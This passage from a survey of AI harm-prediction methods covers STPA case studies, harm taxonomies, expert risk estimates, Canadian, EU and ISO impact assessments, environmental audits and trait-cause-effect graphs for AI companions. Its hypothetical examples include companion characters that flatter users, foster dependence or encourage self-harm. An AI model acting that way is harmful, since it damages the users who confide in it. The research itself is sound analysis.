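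In *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues tested whether STPA reveals social and ethical risks. Their first case was a score that warns American doctors and pharmacists that a patient may be misusing prescription drugs. States introduced such scores to reduce addiction and overdose deaths. Early in the analysis, the team noticed that the score was instead designed to reduce drug diversion (the illegal distribution or abuse of prescription drugs). Patients who lose a prescription because of a high score may turn to something more dangerous, so the score could reduce diversion while deaths rise.

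Other researchers had already identified this mismatch. Jatho and colleagues argue that STPA exposed it immediately, whereas the earlier discovery took substantial research. The comparison is too generous to STPA. The team had no direct access to the scoring system and reconstructed it partly from recent research, which gave them a head start over the researchers who first found the mismatch.

The analysis also produced the more specific prediction that doctors might refuse effective treatment to one patient to protect their own ratings, because the system rates them on their patients as a group. Comparing refusals before and after the ratings began could test this, but Jatho and colleagues did not make that comparison.

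Their second case was police use of facial recognition, for which they listed 21 hazards and 32 unsafe control actions. In one scenario, the software matches a photograph to the wrong person, a witness mistakenly confirms the match, and the police arrest an innocent person. They acknowledge that such failures were already well known. The case shows that STPA can usefully organise existing knowledge about social harm and connect it to developers' decisions, but it gives no evidence that STPA can find harms that weren't already known.

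Rismani and colleagues adapted the method further in a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). While preparing it, they asked machine learning practitioners about STPA and FMEA. The practitioners particularly valued STPA for starting with harms and for mapping how the parts of a complex system affect one another. The researchers then tried STPA on three systems: the program that warns of sepsis in premature babies, an algorithm that sets insulin doses, and image generators for storyboards.

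An auditor might find the sepsis program's accuracy acceptable, but a doctor who misreads a warning or trusts it too much could still misdiagnose a baby. An analyst can find this hazard only by considering the program and the doctor together. The insulin algorithm adjusts doses without human approval, so the analysis has to treat it as a controller. The losses listed for it include patients' comfort and autonomy as well as their lives. For the image generators, one scenario starts with an employee who has no time to review the training data before launch and ends with a poorly designed safety filter.

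Rismani and colleagues also describe a type of scenario they consider specific to AI, in which a model changes through retraining, an update or wider use and the safeguards don't keep up. In the companion app, for example, characters might start hinting at self-harm after an update, using slang that the filter doesn't detect. An analysis done before launch would miss this unless somebody repeated it after the update.

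The lead author checked the hazards from all three cases against published literature and expert opinion. This can catch implausible hazards, but it is a poor test of foresight. The literature can't confirm a predicted harm that nobody has written about, so the most original predictions will look the weakest.

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) compared hazards with observations, though only in simulation. The researchers trained a drone to deliver packages in a forest using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The resulting neural network has no separate parts for navigation and steering that an analyst could examine, so they divided the mission into stages and looked for unsafe control actions in each. In the obstacle-avoidance stage, for example, the drone might turn too weakly to clear a tree.

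In still air, the drone passed a single tree on all 20 test flights, but it sometimes came closer than the permitted 25 centimetres. An evaluator who looked only at the success rate would have missed this. The drone avoided the obstacle on 95% of flights in wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18.

Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the drone was safe to use in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, provided that the obstacles resembled those in training. This is optimistic, because if the 95% success rate means 19 successes in 20 flights, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 75%. It is also unclear how much STPA contributed, because a tester could easily have thought of wind without it. The researchers then added windy practice flights and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but left the results for a later paper.

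### Disputed losses and missing controllers

Engineers can agree before they start that an aircraft crash is a loss. Rismani and colleagues note that STPA was developed in fields with this kind of consensus, but that people disagree about which effects of AI are harmful. A mother may regard her son's nightly hours with a chatbot character as a loss, while he regards them as the best part of his day. Whichever view the analysts adopt at the start, they will apply the remaining steps of STPA just as thoroughly, and the finished document may look more objective than that initial choice was.

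Rismani and colleagues concede that a written list of losses can't force an analyst to be thorough, but their argument that it exposes omissions has some merit. A reader can check six losses in a minute, whereas an omission hidden in the design of a test might go unnoticed for years. But readers can only notice omissions they can think of. An analyst who overlooks privacy, which is easy to do, can readily add it once a reader asks about it. A kind of harm that nobody has yet experienced is no more likely to occur to the reader than to the analyst.

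Some social harms have no obvious controller. Suppose teenagers in a town gradually stop confiding in one another because many of them confide in AI characters instead. This also harms teenagers who never installed an app. No single reply caused the change, and several competing apps may have contributed. An analyst could blame one operator's target for minutes of use, but dropping that target might not lead the teenagers to confide in one another again.

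Jatho and colleagues encountered a milder form of this difficulty. The losses in their cases fell on many people and were hard to attribute to any one component. They warn that a team can struggle to decide which controllers to study unless it defines the problem carefully. For facial recognition, they made the analysis more manageable by separating losses that individuals suffer from losses visible only in society as a whole.

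STPA can still be useful in such cases because it can reveal a missing controller. A diagram of who controls what can show that no company or public body has both the information to notice the change in the town and the authority to respond. A regulator could then require the operators to share data, or could pay for a regular survey of teenagers. But the analyst will draw this diagram only after somebody has thought of the teenagers who never installed the app.

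Rismani and colleagues advise analysts to look for such losses outside STPA, in regulations, research with the affected communities and existing taxonomies of harm. The guideline points to a taxonomy with five broad categories. If an analyst relies on a taxonomy that omits a harm, the analysis will probably omit it too.

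## Harm taxonomies

The gaps in a harm taxonomy depend on where its makers looked for harms. Many looked in published research. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby et al., 2022), for example, surveys computing papers about harm and groups the findings into recurring themes. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava et al., 2026) uses posts by the public instead. A language model found 575,000 posts about AI harms among 5.7 million Reddit posts, reduced them to short phrases, merged phrases with the same meaning, and arranged the 20,000 most common phrases into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) lists 66 kinds of harm in 11 categories and checks the categories against 11 ethical theories.

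An analyst can use the finished taxonomy as a checklist, asking for each category whether the system could cause that kind of harm. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies do this in design reviews, before a system goes into use.

### From 21 risks to 1,725

In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, published a taxonomy of 21 risks from language models. It groups them into six areas: discrimination and hate speech, information hazards such as leaks of private data, misinformation, malicious uses, harms from human-computer interaction, and environmental and socioeconomic harms.

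"Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems" (2023) describes three layers at which to look for harms. For a companion app, a tester at the capability layer would check whether the model ever encourages self-harm. At the human interaction layer, a researcher would study what happens to teenagers who talk to the app every night. At the systemic impact layer, a researcher would study whether teenagers across a town stop confiding in one another.

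Shelby and colleagues distinguished five kinds of sociotechnical harm. Representational harms demean or stereotype a group, and allocative harms deprive people of money or opportunities. Quality-of-service harms occur when a system works worse for some people than for others. Interpersonal harms damage relationships or a person's well-being, and social system harms affect society as a whole. The researchers found the most agreement and the deepest research on representational and allocative harms, which leaves less research to draw on when studying companion apps, whose most obvious harms are interpersonal.

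Slattery and colleagues built the MIT AI Risk Repository from existing taxonomies. They found 74 frameworks through a database search and expert recommendations, and extracted 1,725 risks from them. They then started with Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy and revised it repeatedly until the risks fit its categories. The resulting taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains. Six of the domains correspond closely to Weidinger and colleagues' six areas, and the seventh covers failures and limitations of AI systems. Because one taxonomy was built from the other, their agreement is weak evidence that either is complete.

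The repository also has three causal labels. *Entity* records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, *intent* whether the outcome is intentional, and *timing* whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. Each label has a third option, "other", for unclear or mixed cases. The coders attributed 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to humans. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address risks caused by AI systems with technical standards and those caused by humans with training requirements. This suggestion reads too much into the labels, because the coders recorded how each source presented a risk's cause without judging whether that was correct.

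According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the first version of the repository, released in August 2024, contained about 770 risks from 43 frameworks. The total has since more than doubled, but different frameworks often list the same risks, so the number of distinct risks may not have doubled. The latest version, from December 2025, added nine frameworks but no new subdomains. The 24 existing subdomains are either nearly complete or so broad that almost any risk would fit one of them.

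### The companion chatbot on a checklist

The table applies six of the 24 subdomains to the companion app. The second column contains the analyst's own examples, and the other columns use the repository's labels.

| Subdomain | Possible match in the app | Entity | Intent | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure to toxic content | A character encourages a user to injure himself | AI | Unintentional | Post-deployment |
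| Compromise of privacy | The app leaks notes from earlier chats | AI | Unintentional | Post-deployment |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | A user writes a character that coaxes secrets out of others for blackmail | Human | Intentional | Post-deployment |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | A user becomes dependent on a character | Other | Unintentional | Post-deployment |
| Competitive dynamics | The operator rushes out a new model to keep up with a rival | Human | Unintentional | Pre-deployment |
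| Lack of capability or robustness | The filter misses an indirect mention of suicide | AI | Unintentional | Post-deployment |

The second row shows the method at its best. The checklist leads the analyst straight to privacy, which the STPA of the same app did not list among its losses.

Without the second column, though, the table gives very little information about this app. The label "Overreliance and unsafe use" doesn't show how a user becomes dependent, so the operator can't tell whether to change the notifications, the memory or the training reward. It doesn't show who is at risk either. The subdomain's definition covers emotional dependence, misplaced trust in a medical emergency and weakened social ties. The three causal labels, with three options each, divide the 24 subdomains into 24 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 648 cells, but a 15-year-old who has stopped seeing his friends is still in the same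 cell as a pensioner who asks a chatbot about chest pain instead of calling an ambulance. The label "post-deployment" covers any time from the app's launch to its closure.

A framework from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, partly fixes this. It requires an analyst to identify the affected entity, which can be a group such as minors, and a link between the AI system's behaviour and the harm. It also separates harms that have occurred from probable, implied and speculative ones. A harm counts as probable only if the system is already in use and a clearly defined entity is at risk. Before the app's launch, the teenagers' dependence could therefore be at most an implied harm, and classifying it as one would require evidence that it could reasonably occur.

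### Do coders choose the same labels?

Two people who apply the same taxonomy may choose different labels. A common measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree on 80% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

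Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether outsiders can reliably apply their taxonomies. One person coded each risk, consulting the team when necessary. Rowe and colleagues tested their taxonomy by having two researchers judge whether all, some or none of the labels a language model had assigned to each of 60 posts were correct. The researchers agreed on 71.7% of the posts. After resolving their disagreements, they judged 89.2% of the model's labels correct. This figure probably overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers saw its labels before forming their own judgments and because it doesn't count labels the model missed.

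In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three coders applied a taxonomy of AI security incidents to five cases. Their agreement ranged from 0.65 to 0.78 on a similar index and was lowest on the questions about harm. Agreement between language models and the coders was lower, at about 0.55.

Models have done better on a narrower task. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) compared how people and a model judged whether incident reports matched a precise question, such as one about chatbots that encourage self-harm. On that question, average agreement (kappa) was 0.68 between two people and 0.81 between the model and a person. On injuries from self-driving cars, it was 0.56 and 0.69. Each question had only three or four human raters, so this is weak evidence that the model matched people's judgement. It also doesn't show that a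 model could choose well among 24 overlapping subdomains.

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) found that three language models given the same definitions agreed unanimously more often than three people did. The people tended to put a conversation in a neighbouring category, such as financial harm instead of non-violent crime, even when both applied. But models that learned from similar text can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that a label is correct. The same caution applies to *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), in which a model labelled each incident three times and the researchers kept the categories that appeared at least twice, because repeating the labelling reduces random errors but doesn't correct a consistent bias.

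Agreement also depends on the kind of harm. For *DisaBench* (2026), people judged whether language models' responses were harmful to disabled people. They agreed most about physical harm and stereotyping. Kappa was only 0.09 for responses that might express pity and 0.18 for those that might erase disabled people. Coders will probably find it similarly hard to agree about an AI companion that slowly displaces a teenager's friends. CSET developed its taxonomy partly to reduce variation between annotators, but *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that such variation remained a challenge.

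More training would reduce disagreement between coders, but the categories themselves cause some of it. Four rows of the table could describe the same night: the operator rushed out a model, the filter missed a phrase, the boy depended on the character, and the character encouraged him to hurt himself. Each subdomain describes a different part of one causal chain, so a coder who can choose only one must decide which part matters most. Slattery and colleagues accept that their domains overlap, and asked coders to choose the most relevant category.

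Khan and Prithula claim to have avoided the problem, but a harm can still belong to several of their categories. For each category, they asked whether removing it would leave some morally important harm that the others could not cover. Every category passed, which shows that all of them are needed. Their list includes "mental health harm", "cognitive and psychological tech harm" and a type for social isolation, and the boy could fit all three.

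### From categories to ranked expectations

The repository doesn't estimate how likely or severe its risks are. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries to estimate both. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others' answers and reasons. The study ran three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

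The experts assessed severity only for subdomains they knew about. The number with relevant expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", nobody adds new safeguards against AI risks, while in "pragmatic mitigations", governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

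These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Probability of catastrophe (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

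The order of the risks in the table means little, since only 0.05 points separate the first from the fifth. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, five remained above 10%, and all 24 were still above 5%.

The experts also rated who was most vulnerable to each risk and who was most responsible for addressing it. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were equal to it. The experts rated users and other affected people as the most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI and public authorities as the most responsible.

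These estimates are easier to test than a category alone because they have a deadline, September 2030, and some numerical thresholds. Expected values add up even when events are correlated, so the experts' averages imply an expected total of at least 18 × 0.10 = 1.8 categories with a catastrophe by then under business as usual. But one disaster could count in several categories, and people may disagree about whether some outcomes on the scale, such as "global democratic collapse", have happened. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, that will be some evidence against the estimates, but it won't clearly refute them.

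Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts they surveyed are risk specialists rather than proven forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. In earlier research, domain experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did.

Overreliance, the subdomain closest to the companion app's main dangers, ranked eighth when all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, but only 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may have missed some of what worried people. This seems likely, because the scale has separate columns for property damage, privacy and democratic norms, among others, but none for psychological harm or lost relationships. An expert who expected millions of lonely teenagers would have had no obvious place to record that expectation. An operator who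 set priorities by the severity ranking would probably address the boy's dependence near the end.

### Remembered harms and new ones

The best argument for using a taxonomy is that it reminds analysts of harms they would otherwise forget. The frameworks in the repository cover an average of only eight of its 24 subdomains, so an analyst who relied on a typical one would miss two-thirds of them. A taxonomy also gives people a shared vocabulary. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" can mean keeping a model from leaking its training data or freedom from government surveillance. A company that has dealt with the first could sincerely tell a regulator worried about the second that it has addressed privacy.

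However, a taxonomy can only list harms that somebody has already thought of or experienced. Rowe and colleagues found that their Reddit categories fully covered 13 of the repository's 24 subdomains, partly covered eight and missed three, including the centralisation of power, which people rarely mention when writing about their own lives. But the posts described harms that the repository lacked, such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion.

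The companion app could cause the same grief. An analyst using the repository's checklist might tick "overreliance" without considering how a shutdown would affect users. The Reddit taxonomy would alert the analyst to this harm, but only because other people had already lost their companions and written about it. The taxonomy could also miss harms to people who don't post on Reddit, whose users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated.

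A broad category can also let people claim that a harm was predicted when nobody predicted it. If some of the app's users lose their friends, someone can point to the words "weaken social ties" in the repository's definition of overreliance and call that a prediction.

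## Impact assessments

A law or company policy often requires an impact assessment before a particular system goes into use, whereas consulting a harm taxonomy is voluntary. Impact assessments come from environmental law, which requires the developer of a mine or motorway to describe the likely damage before work begins. In Canada's version for software, the answers to a questionnaire produce a score that determines what a government department must do next.

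### From answers to duties in Canada

Canadian departments use software to help decide, for instance, which benefit claims to process first. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) and publish the results before a system covered by the directive goes into production. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers any system that makes or supports a decision that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.

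The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. A team from several disciplines should complete it at the start of the design phase, and again before production to check that the answers describe the system the department actually built. The team must consult the department's lawyers and should consult its privacy office. Answers about risk earn points, up to these limits:

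| Area | Typical subject | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automation, disadvantaged groups among the clients | 10 | 22 |
| System | Capabilities, who developed it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The kind of decision it makes or supports | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health and income, and whether they are reversible | 20 | 52 |
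| Data | Use of personal information, security classification | 16 | 55 |
| Total | | 65 | 169 |

The total is the raw impact score. The mitigation questions, which cover measures such as consultations, audit trails and ways to appeal, are scored separately, up to a maximum of 77 points. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points deducts 15% from its raw score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, gives the impact level: Level I up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV above that.

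Suppose a department's system scores 95 points for risk. The level then depends on its mitigation score:

- with 61 mitigation points (79%): 95 ÷ 169 = 56%, Level III
- with 62 mitigation points (81%): 0.85 × 95 ÷ 169 = 48%, Level II

A single point can thus change the department's duties. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, projects at Levels II, III and IV must be peer reviewed. The type of review and how far humans are involved in decisions also depend on the level. At every level, the department must test the system, monitor outcomes and give people a way to challenge a decision.

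The score helps to decide how much care a system needs, but it measures severity only roughly. A system with all 52 points for impact and none elsewhere would reach only 31%, which is Level II, "moderate impact". No real system would score this way, but the example shows how much the level depends on things other than harm. A department also earns the 15% deduction by having safeguards, not by showing that they prevent harm.

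A team that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. For risk questions, however, the rule can understate the risk, because a department that has never looked into how long its decisions affect people will score lower than one that knows the effects last for years.

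The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* record a low score for a system that helps to prioritise claims, with 30 points for risk and 29 for mitigation. This put the system at Level I, so the department needed neither a peer review nor a notice to clients. One of the department's answers says that a branch of its staff reviews certain contentious issues to ensure accuracy and fairness. That answer describes a safeguard but does not predict an outcome that could turn out to be wrong, such as that fewer than one in a hundred claimants would wait longer than before.

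If a department underestimates a system's risks and scores it at Level I, the system is exempt from the review most likely to reveal the mistake. Publishing the answers gives some protection, but outsiders may not know enough about the system to dispute them.

### The European assessment and the international standard

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires a *fundamental rights impact assessment* from some deployers, which are organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. Public bodies and private providers of public services must complete one before they first use most of the systems that the Act classes as high-risk. So must any organisation that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, an official online copy of the text, lists what the deployer has to describe:

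- how it will use the system
- for how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- which specific harms those groups risk
- how people will oversee the system
- what it will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints

A deployer that names both a group and a specific harm has made most of a testable prediction. The prediction still needs a time period, which an evaluator could take from the deployer's statement of how long it will use the system. In this respect, an Article 27 assessment is closer to a forecast than the Canadian score is.

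The assessment required by Article 27 has weaker consequences, however. The deployer sends the results to the national market surveillance authority on a standard form and updates them if something changes. The article sets no impact levels with duties attached, and it does not require the authority to approve the assessment before the system is used or the deployer to publish it in full.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the obligation from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For systems already on the market by then, the Act's rules will generally apply only after a significant change in design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also lets deployers reuse relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment, which European privacy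 law already requires for some uses of personal data. This saves work, but a deployer could easily copy a careful section about data storage and give too little thought to harms unrelated to data.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42005 (ISO, 2025) is voluntary guidance for organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI. An organisation that follows it documents the system's data and algorithms, its intended and unintended uses, the people it affects, its reasonably foreseeable benefits and harms, and what could happen if it fails or people misuse it. An annex to the standard contains a taxonomy of harms and benefits.

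In the final draft of the standard, ISO let organisations decide when to do an assessment, but advised them to consider a new one when the system's users, data or performance change, and to complete it before making the change. For the companion app, this could mean a new assessment before every replacement of the language model. But the draft also allows an organisation to write its own definition of "high-risk" and assess only the systems that meet it, so a start-up short of money could write a definition that excludes its only product.

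### Answers for the companion chatbot

The companion app's operator would probably not have to complete any of these assessments. It isn't a Canadian government department, it provides no public service, credit or insurance, and the ISO standard is optional. The table shows how the operator might still answer five questions on subjects the instruments cover.

| Subject | Operator's answer | What could show the answer to be wrong |
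|---|---|---|
| Groups affected (Article 27) | About one million users say they are under 18. | A count of accounts. But this is a fact about the present, so it predicts nothing. |
| Risks to those groups (Article 27) | Some minors may become dependent on a character. | Nothing. A single dependent child would confirm it, and "may" allows for none. |
| Human oversight (Article 27) | Contractors read reported conversations within two days. | Records of late reports. No injury to a user would contradict it. |
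| Foreseeable misuse (ISO/IEC 42005) | In the first year, at least 5% of accounts registered to 13-year-olds will belong to younger children. | Age checks on a random sample of these accounts. |
| Duration and reversibility (Canada) | Of the minors who chat past midnight most nights and then delete the app, 90% will sleep normally again within three months. | A survey of former users. |

Only the answers about younger children and about sleep are predictions that can be checked. The answer about contractors is also precise, and an auditor could check whether the operator keeps its promise. But if nobody reports a boy's conversation, he could injure himself even though the operator has kept that promise. To turn the safeguard into a prediction, the operator would have to estimate how much harm would remain with the safeguard in place. It might write that no more than 20 users a year will seriously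 injure themselves within a day of confiding in a character that did not offer help.

A company lawyer would probably delete that sentence, because a plaintiff could use it as proof that the company expected injuries. The same fear may affect what companies tell investors about AI risks. A statement such as "Contractors read reported conversations" is much safer for the operator, so an assessment can contain many accurate statements about safeguards and almost nothing about what will happen to users. Software that helps complete the form could worsen this problem by producing such statements faster.

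### How good are algorithmic assessments?

There seems to be no published audit that compares the predictions in a large set of algorithmic impact assessments with what later happened. The available evidence mostly concerns how well organisations carry out the assessments. The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) found that many organisations that develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically, and that awareness of the different rights at stake remains low. An organisation that doesn't know which rights its system could affect will probably leave some harms out of its assessment.

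*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, divides the European assessment into five phases and includes a questionnaire. The guide may help organisations predict harms better than they would without it, but nobody can yet tell, because the first assessments that Article 27 requires are still a year away.

Canada has more experience, but the Treasury Board team has changed its tool over time. World Privacy Forum (2024), a privacy research group, reports that the team revised the scoring, among other changes, and considers the AIA a work in progress. A score of 30 from one version may therefore not mean the same as a 30 from another. The *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation document, lists peer review, periodic review and the timing of publication among the challenges. These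 also matter for checking accuracy, since an auditor needs to know what the department predicted before it saw the results.

The effort that goes into an assessment also varies. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, an early version of the questionnaire, gives a completion time of 35 minutes. A team can't discover how a system will affect people in that time, though it may be able to enter answers it has already worked out over several weeks.

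Researchers have also written predictions of this kind. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required authors to include a statement of their work's *broader impact*, covering good and bad consequences for society. The following year it replaced the statement with a checklist. The requirement made many technical researchers write about harm, perhaps for the first time, but their statements are poorly suited to testing how well people predict harm. A paper about a faster way to train image classifiers, for example, has no operator, users or launch date. If its impact statement included a warning that the method could assist surveillance, an evaluator would have trouble deciding which cameras to examine, or when to conclude that the warning was a false alarm.

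### Environmental predictions checked against outcomes

Environmental impact assessment has a much longer record. Auditors have gone back to finished projects and tested the original predictions against measurements. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* used site visits, interviews and documents to examine 865 predictions from 28 British projects.

They could check only 488 of the 865 predictions (56%), mainly because the others lacked data, were vague or ambiguous, or concerned effects that depended on timing. They judged 383 of the 488 (78%) accurate or nearly accurate and 105 (22%) inaccurate. Accuracy across all 865 predictions could be anywhere from 44% (383 ÷ 865), if all 377 unchecked predictions were wrong, to 88% (760 ÷ 865), if all were right.

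In the United States, Paul Culhane's audit compared 239 forecasts from 29 environmental impact statements with what happened. Few proved inaccurate, but only 30% were clearly close to the outcome. Almost as many counted as accurate mainly because they were so vague. The five broad headings for the companion app were also too vague, but the impact statements were real documents that agencies used to make decisions. "Decision Making by Voluminous Speculation", a chapter by Culhane on these statements, appears in the proceedings of an environmental conference published by the Government of Canada (1987).

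Ralf Buckley's stricter 1991 audit of Australian statements covered only quantified, testable and important predictions, and found that their average accuracy was 44%. The British and Australian audits selected predictions and measured accuracy differently, so the results don't show that Australian assessors were worse than British ones. A British prediction could count as "nearly accurate" without containing a number. The comparison suggests that a high success rate may partly reflect a lenient test.

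The British researchers found only six unpredicted impacts across all 28 projects, and Culhane also found very few. EIANZ's *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from a professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, likewise describes entirely missed impacts as rare, but over- and underestimates as common. Environmental assessors therefore seem to be good at listing the kinds of harm but much worse at predicting their size.

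Part of this success may come from how auditors work. They start from a list of predictions and look for matching data, so they are less likely to notice an effect that nobody thought to measure. *The Role of Monitoring and Auditing in Environmental Impact Assessment (EIA) Process* (Ahammed, 2007) describes monitoring and auditing as two of the weakest areas of environmental assessment worldwide. An audit could miss a dam's effect on fish if nobody measured the fish before or after construction, so the true number of unpredicted impacts could easily be higher than six.

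Impact assessments will probably give worse results for AI. People had built roads and quarries for centuries before anyone had to assess them, so assessors knew to look for noise, dust and traffic. Companion chatbots have no comparable history, and an operator may replace the language model several times during the period that a prediction covers. The environmental record shows that organisations can list most harms of a familiar technology in advance, but it gives little reason to think that they could have done so for the first companion apps.

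Predicted benefits also need checking, because they are often used to justify harms. *Years late and millions short* (Collard, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) compared the predicted and actual economic benefits of coal mines in British Columbia. Collard and colleagues point out that decision-makers often approve projects because they expect the benefits to outweigh the environmental damage, but rarely check whether the benefits arrive. The companion app's operator could likewise justify the app's harms by promising relief from loneliness. If an assessor accepted this promise without testing it, they could make a bad decision even with an accurate list of harms.

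### Accountability and self-assessment

In most of these procedures, the organisation that wants to use the system also writes the assessment. It benefits from a low score or a reassuring description, and can get either without lying by choosing vague words. EIANZ suggests that people who write environmental reports may avoid expressing uncertainty partly because they want to appear confident and avoid challenge. An independent assessor would have less reason to be vague or leave out uncertainty, but would also know less about the system. For example, only the companion app's operator can see how many minors are chatting with it at three in the morning.

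Defenders of impact assessment reply that accurate forecasts are only part of its purpose. Ortolano and Shepard (1995) describe the view that environmental assessment forces a "hard look" at a project's effects and helps affected people coordinate. They also report the criticism that this view ignores politics and is unrealistic about how people make decisions. For example, a minister who has promised a dam may read the assessment only to find out how to defend the project. For AI, ISO presents impact assessment as part of a system of trust and accountability that lets an organisation assure affected people that it has considered the effects on them.

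An assessment can be useful even if its predictions are poor. If the question about misuse leads the operator to check ages at sign-up, children are safer whether or not the 5% estimate was accurate. The assessment also creates a record. If it mentions self-harm, the operator can't easily claim after an injury that nobody had thought of it.

But accountability is a weak reason to keep predictions vague. A parent can't hold an operator to the prediction that "some minors may become dependent", because no outcome would prove it wrong. If the prediction included a number and a date, the parent could check it and, if it was wrong, ask what the operator did once it knew. Peter Duinker's chapter "Better Quantitative and Wrong than Qualitative and Untestable!", in the same 1987 proceedings as Culhane's, makes this point in its title.

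Self-assessment would be easier to defend if someone else later compared the answers with the outcomes. Canada already requires much of what this would take, since departments must publish their assessments, monitor the outcomes of their systems and review the assessments on a schedule. They could add a few numerical predictions to the first version of an assessment and report in the next version how each turned out. Peer reviewers could then check the comparison, including for a sample of Level I systems, which currently don't require peer review.

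## Trait-cause-effect graphs

A trait-cause-effect graph shows which features of a system could lead to a predicted harm. If an operator predicts only that some minors may become dependent on a character, readers can't tell which feature of the app would make them dependent. Knox and colleagues introduced the method in November 2025 for AI companions, systems that people bond with as they would with family, friends or romantic partners.

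In an April 2026 Sony AI interview, *Studying the Risks and Benefits of AI Companions*, Bradley Knox recalled that people were discussing companions in terms borrowed from social media, such as privacy, addiction and misinformation. He said some of those terms still applied, but they missed the relationship between user and companion.

### From traits to causes and effects

A trait is a lasting characteristic of the companion, not a single bad reply. Knox and colleagues collected candidate traits from reported incidents, expert discussions and science fiction. They illustrate one trait with a Ted Chiang novella in which owners of digital pets struggle to keep them running after the pets' virtual world closes. Fiction can suggest a harm before anyone has suffered it, but novelists choose events that make good stories, so an improbable harm is as likely to be listed as a probable one.

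The researchers then connect each trait to a common list of eight causes and a common list of eleven harmful effects. The causes include commercial incentives, short product-design cycles, a lack of established norms for relationships with AI, and misaligned optimisation objectives, such as maximising the time users spend with a companion. The effects are reduced emotional well-being, reduced autonomy, reduced resources, worse human relationships, social exclusion, less contact with the physical world, less social influence from other people, deception, injustice, political strife and death.

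Knox and colleagues analyse four traits in detail:

- **Absence of natural endpoints:** nothing brings the relationship to a close.
- **Vulnerability to product sunsetting:** the company can withdraw the companion or change it beyond recognition.
- **High attachment anxiety:** the companion is needy or jealous.
- **Propensity to engender protectiveness:** the companion seems to suffer or need help, so users want to protect it.

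They discuss another fourteen traits briefly, including flattery, perfect memory, tolerance of abuse and copyability. A criminal could exploit copyability by copying someone's companion, subjecting the copy to simulated torture, and demanding money to stop.

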